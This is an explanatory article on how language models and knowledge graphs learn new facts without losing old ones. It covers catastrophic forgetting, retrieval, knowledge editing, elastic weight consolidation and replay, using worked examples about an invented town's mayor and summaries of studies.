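# Adding facts to a language model without losing old ones: forgetting, knowledge graphs and knowledge editing

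## Facts in a network's weights and facts in a knowledge graph

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, and it can then answer many factual questions from that training alone. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things. Both go out of date. Training a network on new facts tends to worsen some of its answers about old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is large and abrupt. Developers can add or remove a fact in a graph without changing any other entry. Continual learning, which means learning new material over time while keeping the old, therefore looks hard for a network and almost trivial for a graph.

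Suppose voters in the invented town of Eastmere replace their mayor, Ana Ruiz, with Tom Beck. In the knowledge graph, someone replaces the link from Eastmere to Ruiz with one to Beck, and the next query returns Beck. The language model has no such link. Its training texts named Ruiz, so it continues "The mayor of Eastmere is" with "Ana Ruiz" until someone changes its weights or includes the election result in the prompt.

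### How training changes an answer

Those numbers are the weights. The network turns each token (a word or a piece of one) in a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through one layer after another, and each layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights and combines the results. The last layer gives a score to every token that might come next, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has about eight billion weights.

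A training step compares these probabilities with the word that really came next, then shifts the weights a little so that this word becomes more likely. The arithmetic is easy to follow with two possible answers and only the last layer in play. Say that the vector arriving there is (1, 2), that the weights for "Ruiz" are (1, 0.5) and that those for "Beck" are (0, 0). The scores are 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for Ruiz and 0 for Beck, which softmax converts to 88% and 12%. The new training text has "Beck". The loss, a measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, here 2.13. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. The step then follows the rule

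new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

With this loss, the gradient for a weight is the probability of its answer (minus 1 if that answer is right) multiplied by the signal the weight acts on. The gradients are −0.88 and −1.76 for Beck's two weights and +0.88 and +1.76 for Ruiz's. At a learning rate of 0.1, Beck's weights become (0.088, 0.176) and Ruiz's become (0.912, 0.324), which raises Beck's probability to 25%. A second step on the same sentence raises it to 41% and a third to 56%, making the new mayor the network's most likely answer.

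In a real model the gradient runs back through all the layers. The calculation only makes one string of tokens more likely to follow another, and nothing in it refers to Eastmere or to mayors. Forgetting starts because the same weights also help to compute the answers to other questions, so those answers can change too.

Fine-tuning continues this procedure on an already trained model, with a smaller set of examples, and doesn't have to change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, an addition of rank 16 has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% as many. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used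 additions of this rank to train invented facts into Qwen3, a family of open models, one fact at a time. They merged each addition into the model before starting on the next fact, so each fact was stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do.

### No entry for the mayor

Nobody can say which of the model's eight billion weights hold the name of Eastmere's mayor. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, survey the early attempts to locate facts in a model. One influential idea treats a part of each layer, the feed-forward network, as a memory of keys and values. The incoming vector works as an address, and the network returns the content stored there. Experiments that trace how a model's internal signals affect its answer point to the feed-forward networks of the earlier layers as the place where facts are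 stored. But when Zhang and colleagues examined such methods, the methods tended to find only the area tied to the subject of a fact, which here would be Eastmere and not who governs it.

The most striking result of that sort comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), which reports candidate "entity cells" in seven models. These are single neurons in early layers that each give access to one named person or place. Suppressing such a neuron makes the model fail on questions about that entity, and activating it is often enough to bring up facts about the entity. The effect is clearest in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and weaker in the others. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the neuron gives access to everything the model can recall about an entity rather than to a single fact, whereas someone updating the name of a city's mayor wants to leave the facts about its river and population unchanged.

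Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how two models retrieve single facts. They took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and replaced the signals at some layers with signals from a matching prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need its own processing at those layers. For most facts, the model needed several layers to produce the answer, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, deeper in the network, that could produce the same answer.

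Whether a model answers correctly about a fact can also depend on the form of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) reasoned that if one record served every form of question, a model that had learned to name the capital of France in answer to an open question should also pick it from a list, provided it could handle lists at all. They followed a model called OLMo-3-7B through its training and found that in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the fact had not appeared in the other form by the time it should have. They then searched finished models for small sets of components that mattered to one fact in one form of question. In a test on countries' official languages, removing such a set cut accuracy on its own fact and form by 29% to 89%, and changed accuracy on the same fact in other forms, or on other facts in the same form, by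 at most 8%. This suggests that the network's components are organized by fact and form of question together, rather than by fact alone. A change that corrects the answer to an open question about Eastmere's mayor may therefore leave the multiple-choice answer as it was.

### Triples, links and retrieval

In a knowledge graph the unit is the fact. Each one is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital-of, Paris). A small graph for the running example might hold four:

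- (Eastmere, mayor, Ana Ruiz)
- (Ana Ruiz, party, Greens)
- (Tom Beck, party, Liberals)
- (Eastmere, county, Norland)

To find the party of Eastmere's mayor, a program starts at Eastmere, follows the link "mayor" to Ana Ruiz and then the link "party" to the Greens. After the election, an editor replaces the object of the first triple with Tom Beck. The same two steps now lead to the Liberals, although the editor hasn't changed any triple about parties. The answer to a question about the county stays the same. Different wordings of a question use the same record once a program has translated them into a starting point and a series of links. Elhelo and colleagues call this property a single source of truth and found that language models lack it.

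All of this applies to the triples themselves. Many systems also train vectors for the entities and relations in a graph to predict missing links, and those vectors are weights like any others. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2026) covers forgetting in these vectors.

A graph returns names, but most people want sentences, or want to ask a question without first translating it into links. Retrieval connects the graph to a language model. A program finds the stored items relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model uses them to write its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave the method its usual name. It paired a model with a searchable index of Wikipedia and showed that swapping the index updated the answers as the world changed. O'Neill and colleagues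 tested a model on invented facts it had not been trained on. It got 4% of the questions right without help and 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, under lenient marking that accepted any answer containing that fact. They supplied the correct fact themselves, so the test did not include search errors.

### What continual learning asks for

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, split the task into three parts. A model that trains on newer text should keep lasting facts, such as Barack Obama's birth in Honolulu. It should update outdated facts, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club, which changed from Juventus to Manchester United in 2021. It should also acquire facts that its old text could not contain, such as the winner of the 2020 American election for a model whose training text dates from April 2019. They measure the trade-off by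 dividing the loss on lasting facts by the sum of the gains on updated and new ones, so zero means no forgetting. A model that drops 6 points on lasting facts and gains 8 on updated facts and 4 on new ones scores 6 / (8 + 4) = 0.5, or half a lasting fact lost for each fact gained.

The ratio counts facts one by one, but continual learning in the full sense also requires using old and new facts together. For example, one invented fact in the study by O'Neill and colleagues is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. To work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a system must combine this new fact with an old one, that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C. A system could recite both facts and still answer incorrectly.

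### Four kinds of change

"Updating" a fact can mean several things. Zhang and colleagues distinguish insertion, modification and erasure, but count changes to both outdated and erroneous facts as modification. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) likewise defines an edit as giving a triple a new object, whether the old one was "outdated or incorrect". Treating the two alike does no harm when the question is "Who is the mayor?", but it matters for questions about the past, because an outdated fact was once true.

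| Change | What happened | Mayor now | Mayor in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | The store had no mayor for Eastmere; an editor enters Beck, elected in 2026 | Beck | No answer, as before |
| Replacing | Ruiz held office until Beck won in 2026 | Beck | Ruiz |
| Correcting | The entry for Ruiz was a mistake; Beck has held office since 2022 | Beck | Beck |
| Removing | The only source for Ruiz proves worthless, and there is no other | No answer | No answer |

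Database theorists distinguished replacing outdated facts from correcting mistaken ones long before language models. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon call a change an "update" when the world has changed, as when a firm raises Joe's salary by 5%, and a "revision" when new information arrives about a world that has stayed the same. They argue that no one set of rules can govern both. An outdated statement has a history to preserve, unlike a mistaken one, because it was once true and can become true again. *Carpe Diem* (2023) gives the American presidency as an example of a fact that expired, since Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump in 2021. Trump has been president again since January 2025.

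Removing a fact differs from the other three because it supplies no new answer. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) contrasts removing private information with replacing one British prime minister with another. A training step like the one above needs a right answer to push the model towards, and after a removal the only right answer is that the system cannot answer.

### The argument for a separate store

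The ease of changing a graph suggests a way around forgetting, which is to stop putting changeable facts into the weights at all. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Whatever a system must keep current can be written as separate statements.
2. Adding or removing one statement in a store leaves the others unchanged.
3. A language model that receives the relevant statements from the store answers from them.

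Therefore the model and the store together learn continually without forgetting.

The first premise easily covers mayors, prices and football clubs, but it must also cover everything else the system should keep learning. The second concerns only the store and would hold without a language model. The third concerns the model's behaviour, even when the prompt contradicts its training. If the prompt contains "Tom Beck" and the weights encode "Ana Ruiz", the model must answer "Beck". If all three premises hold, new facts enter the store as new statements, old facts survive because neither their statements nor the weights have changed, and the model can combine old and new facts when both are in its prompt.

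People who build such systems make this argument in nearly the same words. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, record events in a growing graph with dated links and keep the language model frozen. For each question, their program finds matching events, follows the links to neighbouring ones and adds the best-connected results to the prompt. They write that the design is "inherently protected" from catastrophic forgetting because the model never changes after its first training. The best-known system of this kind is HippoRAG 2, a retrieval system that Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, present as a step towards "non-parametric continual learning", meaning continual learning outside the weights.

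The alternatives to an external store are further training and knowledge editing. Further training, on new text in bulk or on chosen facts, has recently worked better than its reputation suggests. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on web pages collected after each model's original training data ended, and five of the six improved on both older and newer facts. The researchers attribute this mainly to the pages, many of which were newer copies of old ones and so repeated old content. Knowledge editing computes a change to selected weights that alters the model's answer about one fact and, ideally, leaves the rest unchanged. The survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) recommends further training for large bodies of new material, editing for a few precise corrections, and retrieval for facts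 that change often or for models whose weights can't be accessed.

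## Why training on a new fact damages old ones

A training step makes one answer more likely by changing weights that other answers also depend on. The effect on another answer depends on how wrong the network was about the new fact and how similar its internal vectors for the two questions are. A memory with only two weights is enough to show both effects, and to show that forgetting can happen even when the memory has room for all the facts.

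### Two facts in two weights

The memory receives a question as a vector k, its key, and returns the number w·k. To get this number, it multiplies each weight in w by the matching entry of the key and adds up the results. Training on a target answer t reduces the squared error ½(t − w·k)². The gradient of this error is −(t − w·k)k, so a step with learning rate η gives

new w = w + η(t − w·k)k.

All the keys here have length 1, so k·k = 1. A step with η = 1 then adds exactly the difference between the correct answer and the memory's current answer, so the memory returns the correct answer for the new fact after one step.

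Suppose the memory has already learned the answer for a key k1. It now takes such a step for another key, k2, where its error is e2. The weights change by e2 times k2, so the answer at k1 changes by

e2 × (k1·k2).

This change is the interference, and k1·k2 is the overlap of the two keys. The overlap is 1 for keys that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular keys and −1 for opposite ones.

Let the memory record which party governs a town, with 1 for the Greens and −1 for the Liberals. Eastmere, with Ana Ruiz still in office, has the key (1, 0) and the target 1. The neighbouring town of Westmere has the key (0.6, 0.8) and a Liberal mayor, so its target is −1. The overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Training starts from weights of zero and takes one town at a time:

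| Step | Weights afterwards | Answer for Eastmere | Answer for Westmere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn Eastmere | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Learn Westmere | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| Eastmere again | (1, −1.28) | 1 | −0.42 |
| Westmere again | (0.65, −1.74) | 0.65 | −1 |

Before the first training step on Westmere, the memory outputs 0.6 for that town, only because its key resembles Eastmere's. The error is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6, and the interference at Eastmere is −1.6 × 0.6 = −0.96. The step therefore lowers the output for Eastmere from 1 to 0.04, almost midway between the values for the two parties.

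The two weights could store both facts. With w = (1, −2), the memory outputs 1 for Eastmere and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 for Westmere. Training did not reach this solution because the second step reduced only the error on Westmere. The weights (0.04, −1.28) give the same error on Westmere as (1, −2) and are closer to the starting point.

Alternating between the towns does reach the solution. Correcting Westmere leaves Eastmere with an error 0.6 times as large as the one just corrected, and correcting Eastmere does the same to Westmere. Each round multiplies the error by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. After successive corrections of Westmere, Eastmere's answer is off by 0.96, 0.35, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02. With an overlap of 0.99, each round would remove only 2% of the error, and the same improvement would take about 200 rounds instead of four.

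A single step can also fit both facts. The part of Westmere's key that is perpendicular to Eastmere's is (0, 0.8), and moving the weights along it cannot affect Eastmere. Adding −2.5 times this vector to (1, 0) gives (1, −2). Null-space editing applies the same idea to trained language models. The method requires a record of the old keys, and every stored fact uses up a direction, so the two-weight memory here is full only after two facts. Similar keys with different answers also require a larger change to the weights. At an overlap of 0.99, the perpendicular step would have to be about seven times as long.

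Keys with an overlap of zero never interfere, whatever the order of training. If Eastmere's key is (1, 0) and Westmere's is (0, 1), each town has its own weight and the memory is a lookup table. A knowledge graph behaves the same way, since a program finds the triple for Eastmere's mayor by an exact match and touches nothing else. But a table has no answer for a key that nobody has entered. The memory with overlapping keys produced an answer for Westmere before any training on it. That answer was wrong, but it would have been useful in a region where neighbouring towns usually vote alike. Likewise, if "Who runs Eastmere?" has an overlap of 0.95 with "Who is the mayor of Eastmere?", then 95% of a correction to one wording reaches the other. Interference and generalization come from the same arithmetic. We call it generalization when the second answer should have changed, and interference when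 it should not.

### From two weights to billions

By calculus, the rule of error times overlap also holds approximately for a small step in a deep network. Training on one question changes the answer to another by about η × error × (g1·g2), where g1 and g2 list how fast each answer changes with every weight in the network. In the two-weight memory, these lists are the keys.

The rest of the example carries over less well. Training also changes the layers that produce the keys, so the overlap changes from step to step. Alternating between facts isn't guaranteed to shrink the error by a constant factor. And because softmax makes each answer's probability depend on the scores of the others, a model can stop giving a correct answer when another answer's score rises, even if the correct answer's score hasn't changed.

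Learning a new fact disturbs unrelated facts less in a wider model. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of many language models, typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so one unrelated fact hardly disturbs another. But 4,096 such disturbances with random signs add up to a shift in an old answer of about the size of a typical error (√4,096 × 1/64 = 1), which is enough to wipe it out. Questions about neighbouring towns, or about two people with the same first name, overlap more than random directions do, so learning the answer to one disturbs the other more.

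Sources disagree about how much large models forget. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that earlier research drew the wrong lesson from small networks. Wider networks forget less, partly because the gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular, and networks that have already trained on a lot of data forget less than fresh ones. Developers also train language models in several stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage wiped out the last. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the toy networks of 35 years ago. Both could be right, because a smaller overlap between gradients reduces the damage per step but only zero overlap prevents it. The success of staged training mainly shows that broad skills survive, and is weaker evidence that a single fact,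 such as a mayor's name, does.

The essay also defends networks by pointing out that when a network fails at an old task, its earlier layers often still carry the information, and retraining the output layer can restore performance. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that training has erased the fact, though the person asking still gets a wrong answer.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to wide attention in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had mastered these, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. The network learned the twos easily, but after a single round of them it no longer answered the ones correctly, and its output was often closer to a wrong total than to the right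 one. In the first rounds it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. Much as with the two towns, 3 + 1 and 3 + 2 are similar inputs that need different answers, so both the overlap and the error are large.

Their second experiment compared a network with people. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to learn a list of word pairs, then a second list that paired the same cues with new responses. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network an equivalent task, with an extra signal to show which list was meant. After comparable practice on the second list, people retained about half of the first list, while the network retained almost none of it. The network had the capacity to hold both lists, because it learned both when the researchers mixed them during training. They tried adding units to the middle layer, changing the learning rate, training longer on the first list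 and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem.

Roger Ratcliff reached similar results in *Connectionist Models of Recognition Memory* (1990), using networks that learned to reproduce patterns in order to recognize them later. One round of training on a new pattern seriously damaged well-learned ones, and the output was often a blend of old and new. Networks forgot less when they had learned patterns in groups rather than one at a time, but they still forgot much. Adding units didn't help. The more a network learned, the worse it became at telling studied patterns from unseen ones, whereas people get better at this as they learn.

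These networks were tiny and started from random weights, so their forgetting rates can't be assumed to apply to a language model. But they do show that training order matters, since the same network could retain the same material when it was presented in mixed order.

### A fast memory beside a slow one

The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg had already called the underlying conflict the stability–plasticity dilemma. A system must be plastic enough to learn new material and stable enough to keep the old. An ordinary neural network generalizes well, but new training easily disrupts what it has learned. A lookup table avoids that disruption but can't generalize at all. People learn new material and keep the old fairly well, which raises the question of how the brain does it.

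James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly offered an answer in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), proposing that the brain has two memory systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores each new experience quickly and keeps it separate from the others. It then replays these experiences to the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, which learns slowly from a mixture of old and new. In one of their simulations, a network that knew about several birds, fish and plants had to learn about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. The network learned quickly when trained on the penguin alone, but this damaged what it knew about other animals. Mixing the penguin in with the earlier examples made learning slower but did little harm.

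A language model paired with a knowledge graph partly resembles this design, and the name of the retrieval system HippoRAG alludes to it. But in the 1995 theory, the fast store trains the slow one, which ends up holding what the facts have in common. In systems like HippoRAG 2, the language model stays frozen, so facts added to the graph stay there and are not transferred to the model.

The brain may have protections against forgetting besides separate stores. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) describes a modelling study in which inhibition acts on individual dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals. In the model, this lets overlapping groups of neurons store different memories without one erasing another, but experiments have not yet confirmed that real brains work this way.

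### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network trained for a long time can also lose the ability to learn. This loss of plasticity is the reverse of forgetting, because earlier learning harms later learning. The two-weight memory can't lose plasticity, because a full corrective step always gets the latest fact right. Deep networks can, because many of their units return zero whenever their combined input is negative. If a unit returns zero for every input, the gradient through it is also zero, and training never changes it again. According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), as many as 90% of a network's units can become inactive in this way during long training.

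Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues showed the effect in image recognition and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. With standard training methods, learning slows, "eventually to a very low level", according to slides by Sutton and Dohare. Continual backpropagation remedies this by periodically resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random weights during training. Networks trained this way keep learning, apparently without limit.

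Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of that work, thinks the ideas behind continual backpropagation can also cure catastrophic forgetting, which he calls "totally curable" on Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. They argue that an agent will always need to update its approximations of the world because the world is so much more complex than the agent. If they are right, the case for keeping changeable facts outside the network is much weaker.

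The results above measure how well a network learns its latest task, which it could do while forgetting every earlier one, so the claim about forgetting needs separate evidence. The method could help because a reset unit can store new material without disturbing units in use.

### Replay

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. Alternating between Eastmere and Westmere was its simplest form. Replay works because it changes the error that training minimizes. The error for Westmere alone is zero along a line of possible weights, most of which give the wrong answer for Eastmere, while the combined error for both towns is zero only at (1, −2).

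However, someone has to keep the old examples, and the collection grows as the network learns more. The slides by Sutton and Dohare describe replay buffers as an admission that standard deep learning does not work for continual learning. This is partly fair, because a network that stays accurate through replay also depends on an external store, which it uses during training instead of when it answers. Replay also preserves any outdated facts in the old examples. If they include last year's articles about Mayor Ruiz, the network will keep learning that she is in office unless someone removes them.

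When the old training examples are unavailable, developers can have the network generate similar text before training it on new material, then mix that text into the new training data. The quality of the generated text is limited by how well the network remembers the old examples at that point.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Another approach keeps no examples and makes important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called their version elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. After a network has learned task A, it trains on task B by reducing

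L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Here L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θ_i is a weight, θ*_i is its value after task A, and the sum runs over all weights. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value. F_i sets the stiffness of that spring, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. F_i comes from the Fisher information and is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the answers in task A, so it is large when a small change in the weight would strongly affect those answers.

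In the two-weight memory, F_i is the square of the matching entry in the old key. After training on Eastmere, whose key is (1, 0), the first weight has a stiffness of 1 and the second has none. Training on Westmere with EWC then leaves the first weight at 1 and moves the second to −2, so the memory gets both facts right.

The opposite order gives a different result. After learning Westmere first, the memory has the weights (−0.6, −0.8), and their stiffnesses are 0.36 and 0.64. To learn Eastmere as well, it must move the first weight to 1 and, to compensate, the second to −2. But Eastmere's key has a zero in second place, so nothing pushes the second weight and its spring holds it where it is. Only the first weight moves, by an amount that depends on λ:

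| λ | Answer for Eastmere (target 1) | Answer for Westmere (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.58 | −0.29 |
| 10 | −0.25 | −0.79 |

No value of λ produces weights that store both facts, although the weights (1, −2) would. Each spring acts on a single weight, while the old fact depends on a combination of the two. The full Fisher matrix records such combinations, but it has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a large network, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

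Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. Each new task rearranged the pixels of every image in the same new order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Springs of equal stiffness preserved the first task much better but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. They also tested sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game up to 1 for human-level play. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary training, while with EWC the network learned several games. That system also used replay over short periods and reserved a few weights for each game, so EWC doesn't account for all of the improvement. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the digit results and found that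 EWC makes the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

### Why penalties fail where replay helps

Learning a handful of image tasks is quite different from learning a hundred thousand facts. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, compared the two remedies on facts. They invented 120,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer, and wrote several short biographies of each. They trained small language models on 100,000 of these people and then on the other 20,000. They counted an answer as correct if the model got its first token right.

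After the first stage, the smaller model, Pythia-160M, answered about 95% of questions about the first group correctly. After the second stage, it answered 9.13% of them correctly without EWC and between 8.69% and 9.10% with EWC at three different strengths, so EWC did not protect the old facts. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model three times as large, retained fewer old facts with EWC, answering between 12.63% and 23.20% of the questions correctly, compared with 25.15% without it. EWC also made the models worse at learning new facts. Pythia gave the complete answer to 68.52% of questions about the new people without EWC, and to at most 39.52% with it.

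Replay gave very different results. When real biographies of the first group made up 10% of the second-stage text, Qwen was right on 94.15% of old facts and 95.53% of new ones.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer model, in which training stores a fact in pieces, one for each token. The token "John" builds up support for every answer that has appeared with it, and the model adds up the support from all the tokens in the question. Training on new people called John changes that support, so answers about the old ones get worse. This is the same overlap as in the town example, but with shared names and phrases instead of town keys. Without protection, the new text alone determines where training ends up. Springs could prevent this only if every one of a token's old associations depended on weights that were important enough, and they argue that this doesn't happen when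 a model stores so many facts. The spring penalty then slows the forgetting but doesn't change where it ends. Replay does change the end point, because it makes the old answers part of the training text.

In the two-weight memory, a stiff spring preserved some of the old answer but made the new one less accurate. The experiment excluded that outcome because the researchers trained each model until it had learned the new facts. That seems a fair requirement for a model meant to learn continually.

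The overlap that lets new facts damage old ones also lets replayed facts protect old facts that are not replayed. When the replayed biographies covered only half of the first group, with two biographies each, Qwen was still right on 82.84% of all old facts. Even if it made no mistakes on the people in that half, it must have been right on more than 65% of the facts about the others. Coverage still matters, because replaying one biography for everybody did clearly better.

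For cases where the original text is unavailable, the researchers built a method that generates replay text. It picks out the snippets of new text to which the model pays most attention and has the old model continue them, which yields replay text close to the new material. At the same 10% share, this kept Qwen at 64.72% on old facts, far above 25.15% but far below the result with the real text. All these models had fewer than a billion weights and the biographies followed templates, so the exact figures may not hold for large models and ordinary prose, although the reason replay works doesn't depend on model size or templates.

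### Graph facts learned as vectors

If forgetting comes from overlap, then a network that stores facts from a knowledge graph should forget them too. Vectors trained to predict missing links offer a direct test. TransE, one of the simplest methods, gives every entity and relation a vector and trains them so that subject plus relation lands close to the object. The vector for Paris plus the vector for "capital of" should land near the vector for France. To answer a question, the program ranks all entities by their distance from that point. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all questions of 1 divided by the right entity's rank, so first place counts 1 and second place counts 1/2.

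Jhajj and Lin (2025), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, trained TransE on FB15k-237, a standard set of 272,115 triples with 237 relations. They divided the triples into four groups, each with its own relations, and trained on one group after another. The score for earlier groups fell by an average of 12.62%. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced the average drop to 6.85%.

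When they divided the same triples at random, forgetting under ordinary training was only 2.81%. Each random group contains most of the relations, so training on later groups also rehearses what the model learned from earlier ones. With the same facts, method and amount of training, changing the order changed forgetting by a factor of more than four. On the random groups, EWC increased forgetting to 5.08%, perhaps because it held back vectors that further training would have improved.

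Here the penalty reduced forgetting but replay did not. With replay of randomly chosen triples, forgetting was 13.78%, slightly more than with no protection. Wang and colleagues found the reverse, and the amount of replay may explain part of the difference. Jhajj and Lin kept 500 triples from each group of about 68,000, which is less than 1%, while the biographies made up 10% of the text in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The vectors also suit EWC better than a language model does. Each entity has its own numbers, so a single weight's importance is more informative than in a model where every fact draws on the same weights.

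*Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* identifies a kind of forgetting that can happen even when the old vectors stay fixed. For example, Paris plus "capital of" might give the point (1, 1), with France the nearest country at (1, 1.2). Someone then adds Italy without changing the existing vectors, and training places it at (1.1, 1.05) because it resembles France. Italy is now closer to the point, so the program answers that Paris is the capital of Italy.

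The researchers measured this with FastKGE, a method that freezes old vectors completely. In one test, the number of entities grew from 2,909 to 14,541 over five rounds. The score on first-round questions stayed at 0.332 when only the original entities could be answers. Earlier studies had measured forgetting this way, so freezing had seemed to prevent it entirely. When all entities could be answers, the score was 0.179. Part of that drop comes from the longer list of candidates. Vectors trained on all the triples at once also scored lower when later entities counted as possible answers to earlier questions, but they lost only 11% of their overall score, against 25% for FastKGE. In another test, which added many relations and few entities, almost all the forgetting came from changes in the old vectors, and without protection the first-round score fell from 0.259 to 0.069.

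Across eight such tests, each update without protection lowered the score on earlier questions by about 16.5% on average. Replay reduced the average loss only to 15.4%, and EWC, the best of the ten methods compared, reduced it to 6.5%. The scores fell even though the triples behind all these vectors were unchanged.

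## What a language model keeps when facts are trained in one at a time

The biography experiments trained models on thousands of new people at once. Elections and price changes happen one at a time, so a model kept current by updating its weights must learn each new fact after earlier ones have changed it. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 models of four and eight billion weights on twenty invented facts, one after another. After the twentieth fact, the smaller model correctly answered between 1% and 46% of the questions about the first nineteen, depending mostly on the training text.

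### Twenty facts in a row

Most of the facts contradict common knowledge, like the one about Zorvathine, the metal that melts when cooled. The researchers compared two kinds of training text. Repeated training shows the model the same sentence in two fixed formats, again and again. Varied training uses 24 different examples of the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, scenarios in which the fact has a consequence, and contrasts with the usual rule. They then asked five kinds of question that had not appeared in training:

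| Kind | What the question asks | Strictly correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How Zorvathine changes phase | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a Zorvathine vessel stays solid while holding liquid nitrogen | No, the cold melts it |
| Counterfactual | How its response to cooling differs from an ordinary metal's | It melts |

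Strict grading accepts only the conclusion that the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the fact but doesn't answer the question. For the question about the vessel, "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" is correct under lenient grading but not under strict grading.

Immediately after repeated training on a fact, the lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher than the strict one, because the model could often recite the fact but not use it. With varied training the gap was 3 to 4 points. Extending repeated training from 24 steps to 192 brought no consistent improvement on the three harder kinds of question. Varying the wording, however, was enough to make the fact more usable. Spending the 192 steps on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts, none of which worked through a consequence of the fact, shrank the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4.

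### Later facts decide what survives

After the model was trained on all twenty facts, its strict accuracy on the first nineteen, excluding counterfactual questions, was 1% with repeated training and 46% with varied training. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

One might suppose that varied examples store a fact more firmly. To check, O'Neill and colleagues trained in one fact and then ten later ones, and varied the text for the earlier fact and the later facts separately. They did this for 24 different earlier facts. Strict accuracy on the earlier fact was:

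| Training of the earlier fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied training of the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Varied training of the earlier fact changed accuracy by −2.4 points, with an interval that includes zero (−9.2 to 4.1). Whether the model keeps the name of Eastmere's mayor therefore depends on how other people train in later facts, and the person who trains in the name cannot protect it by choosing good examples.

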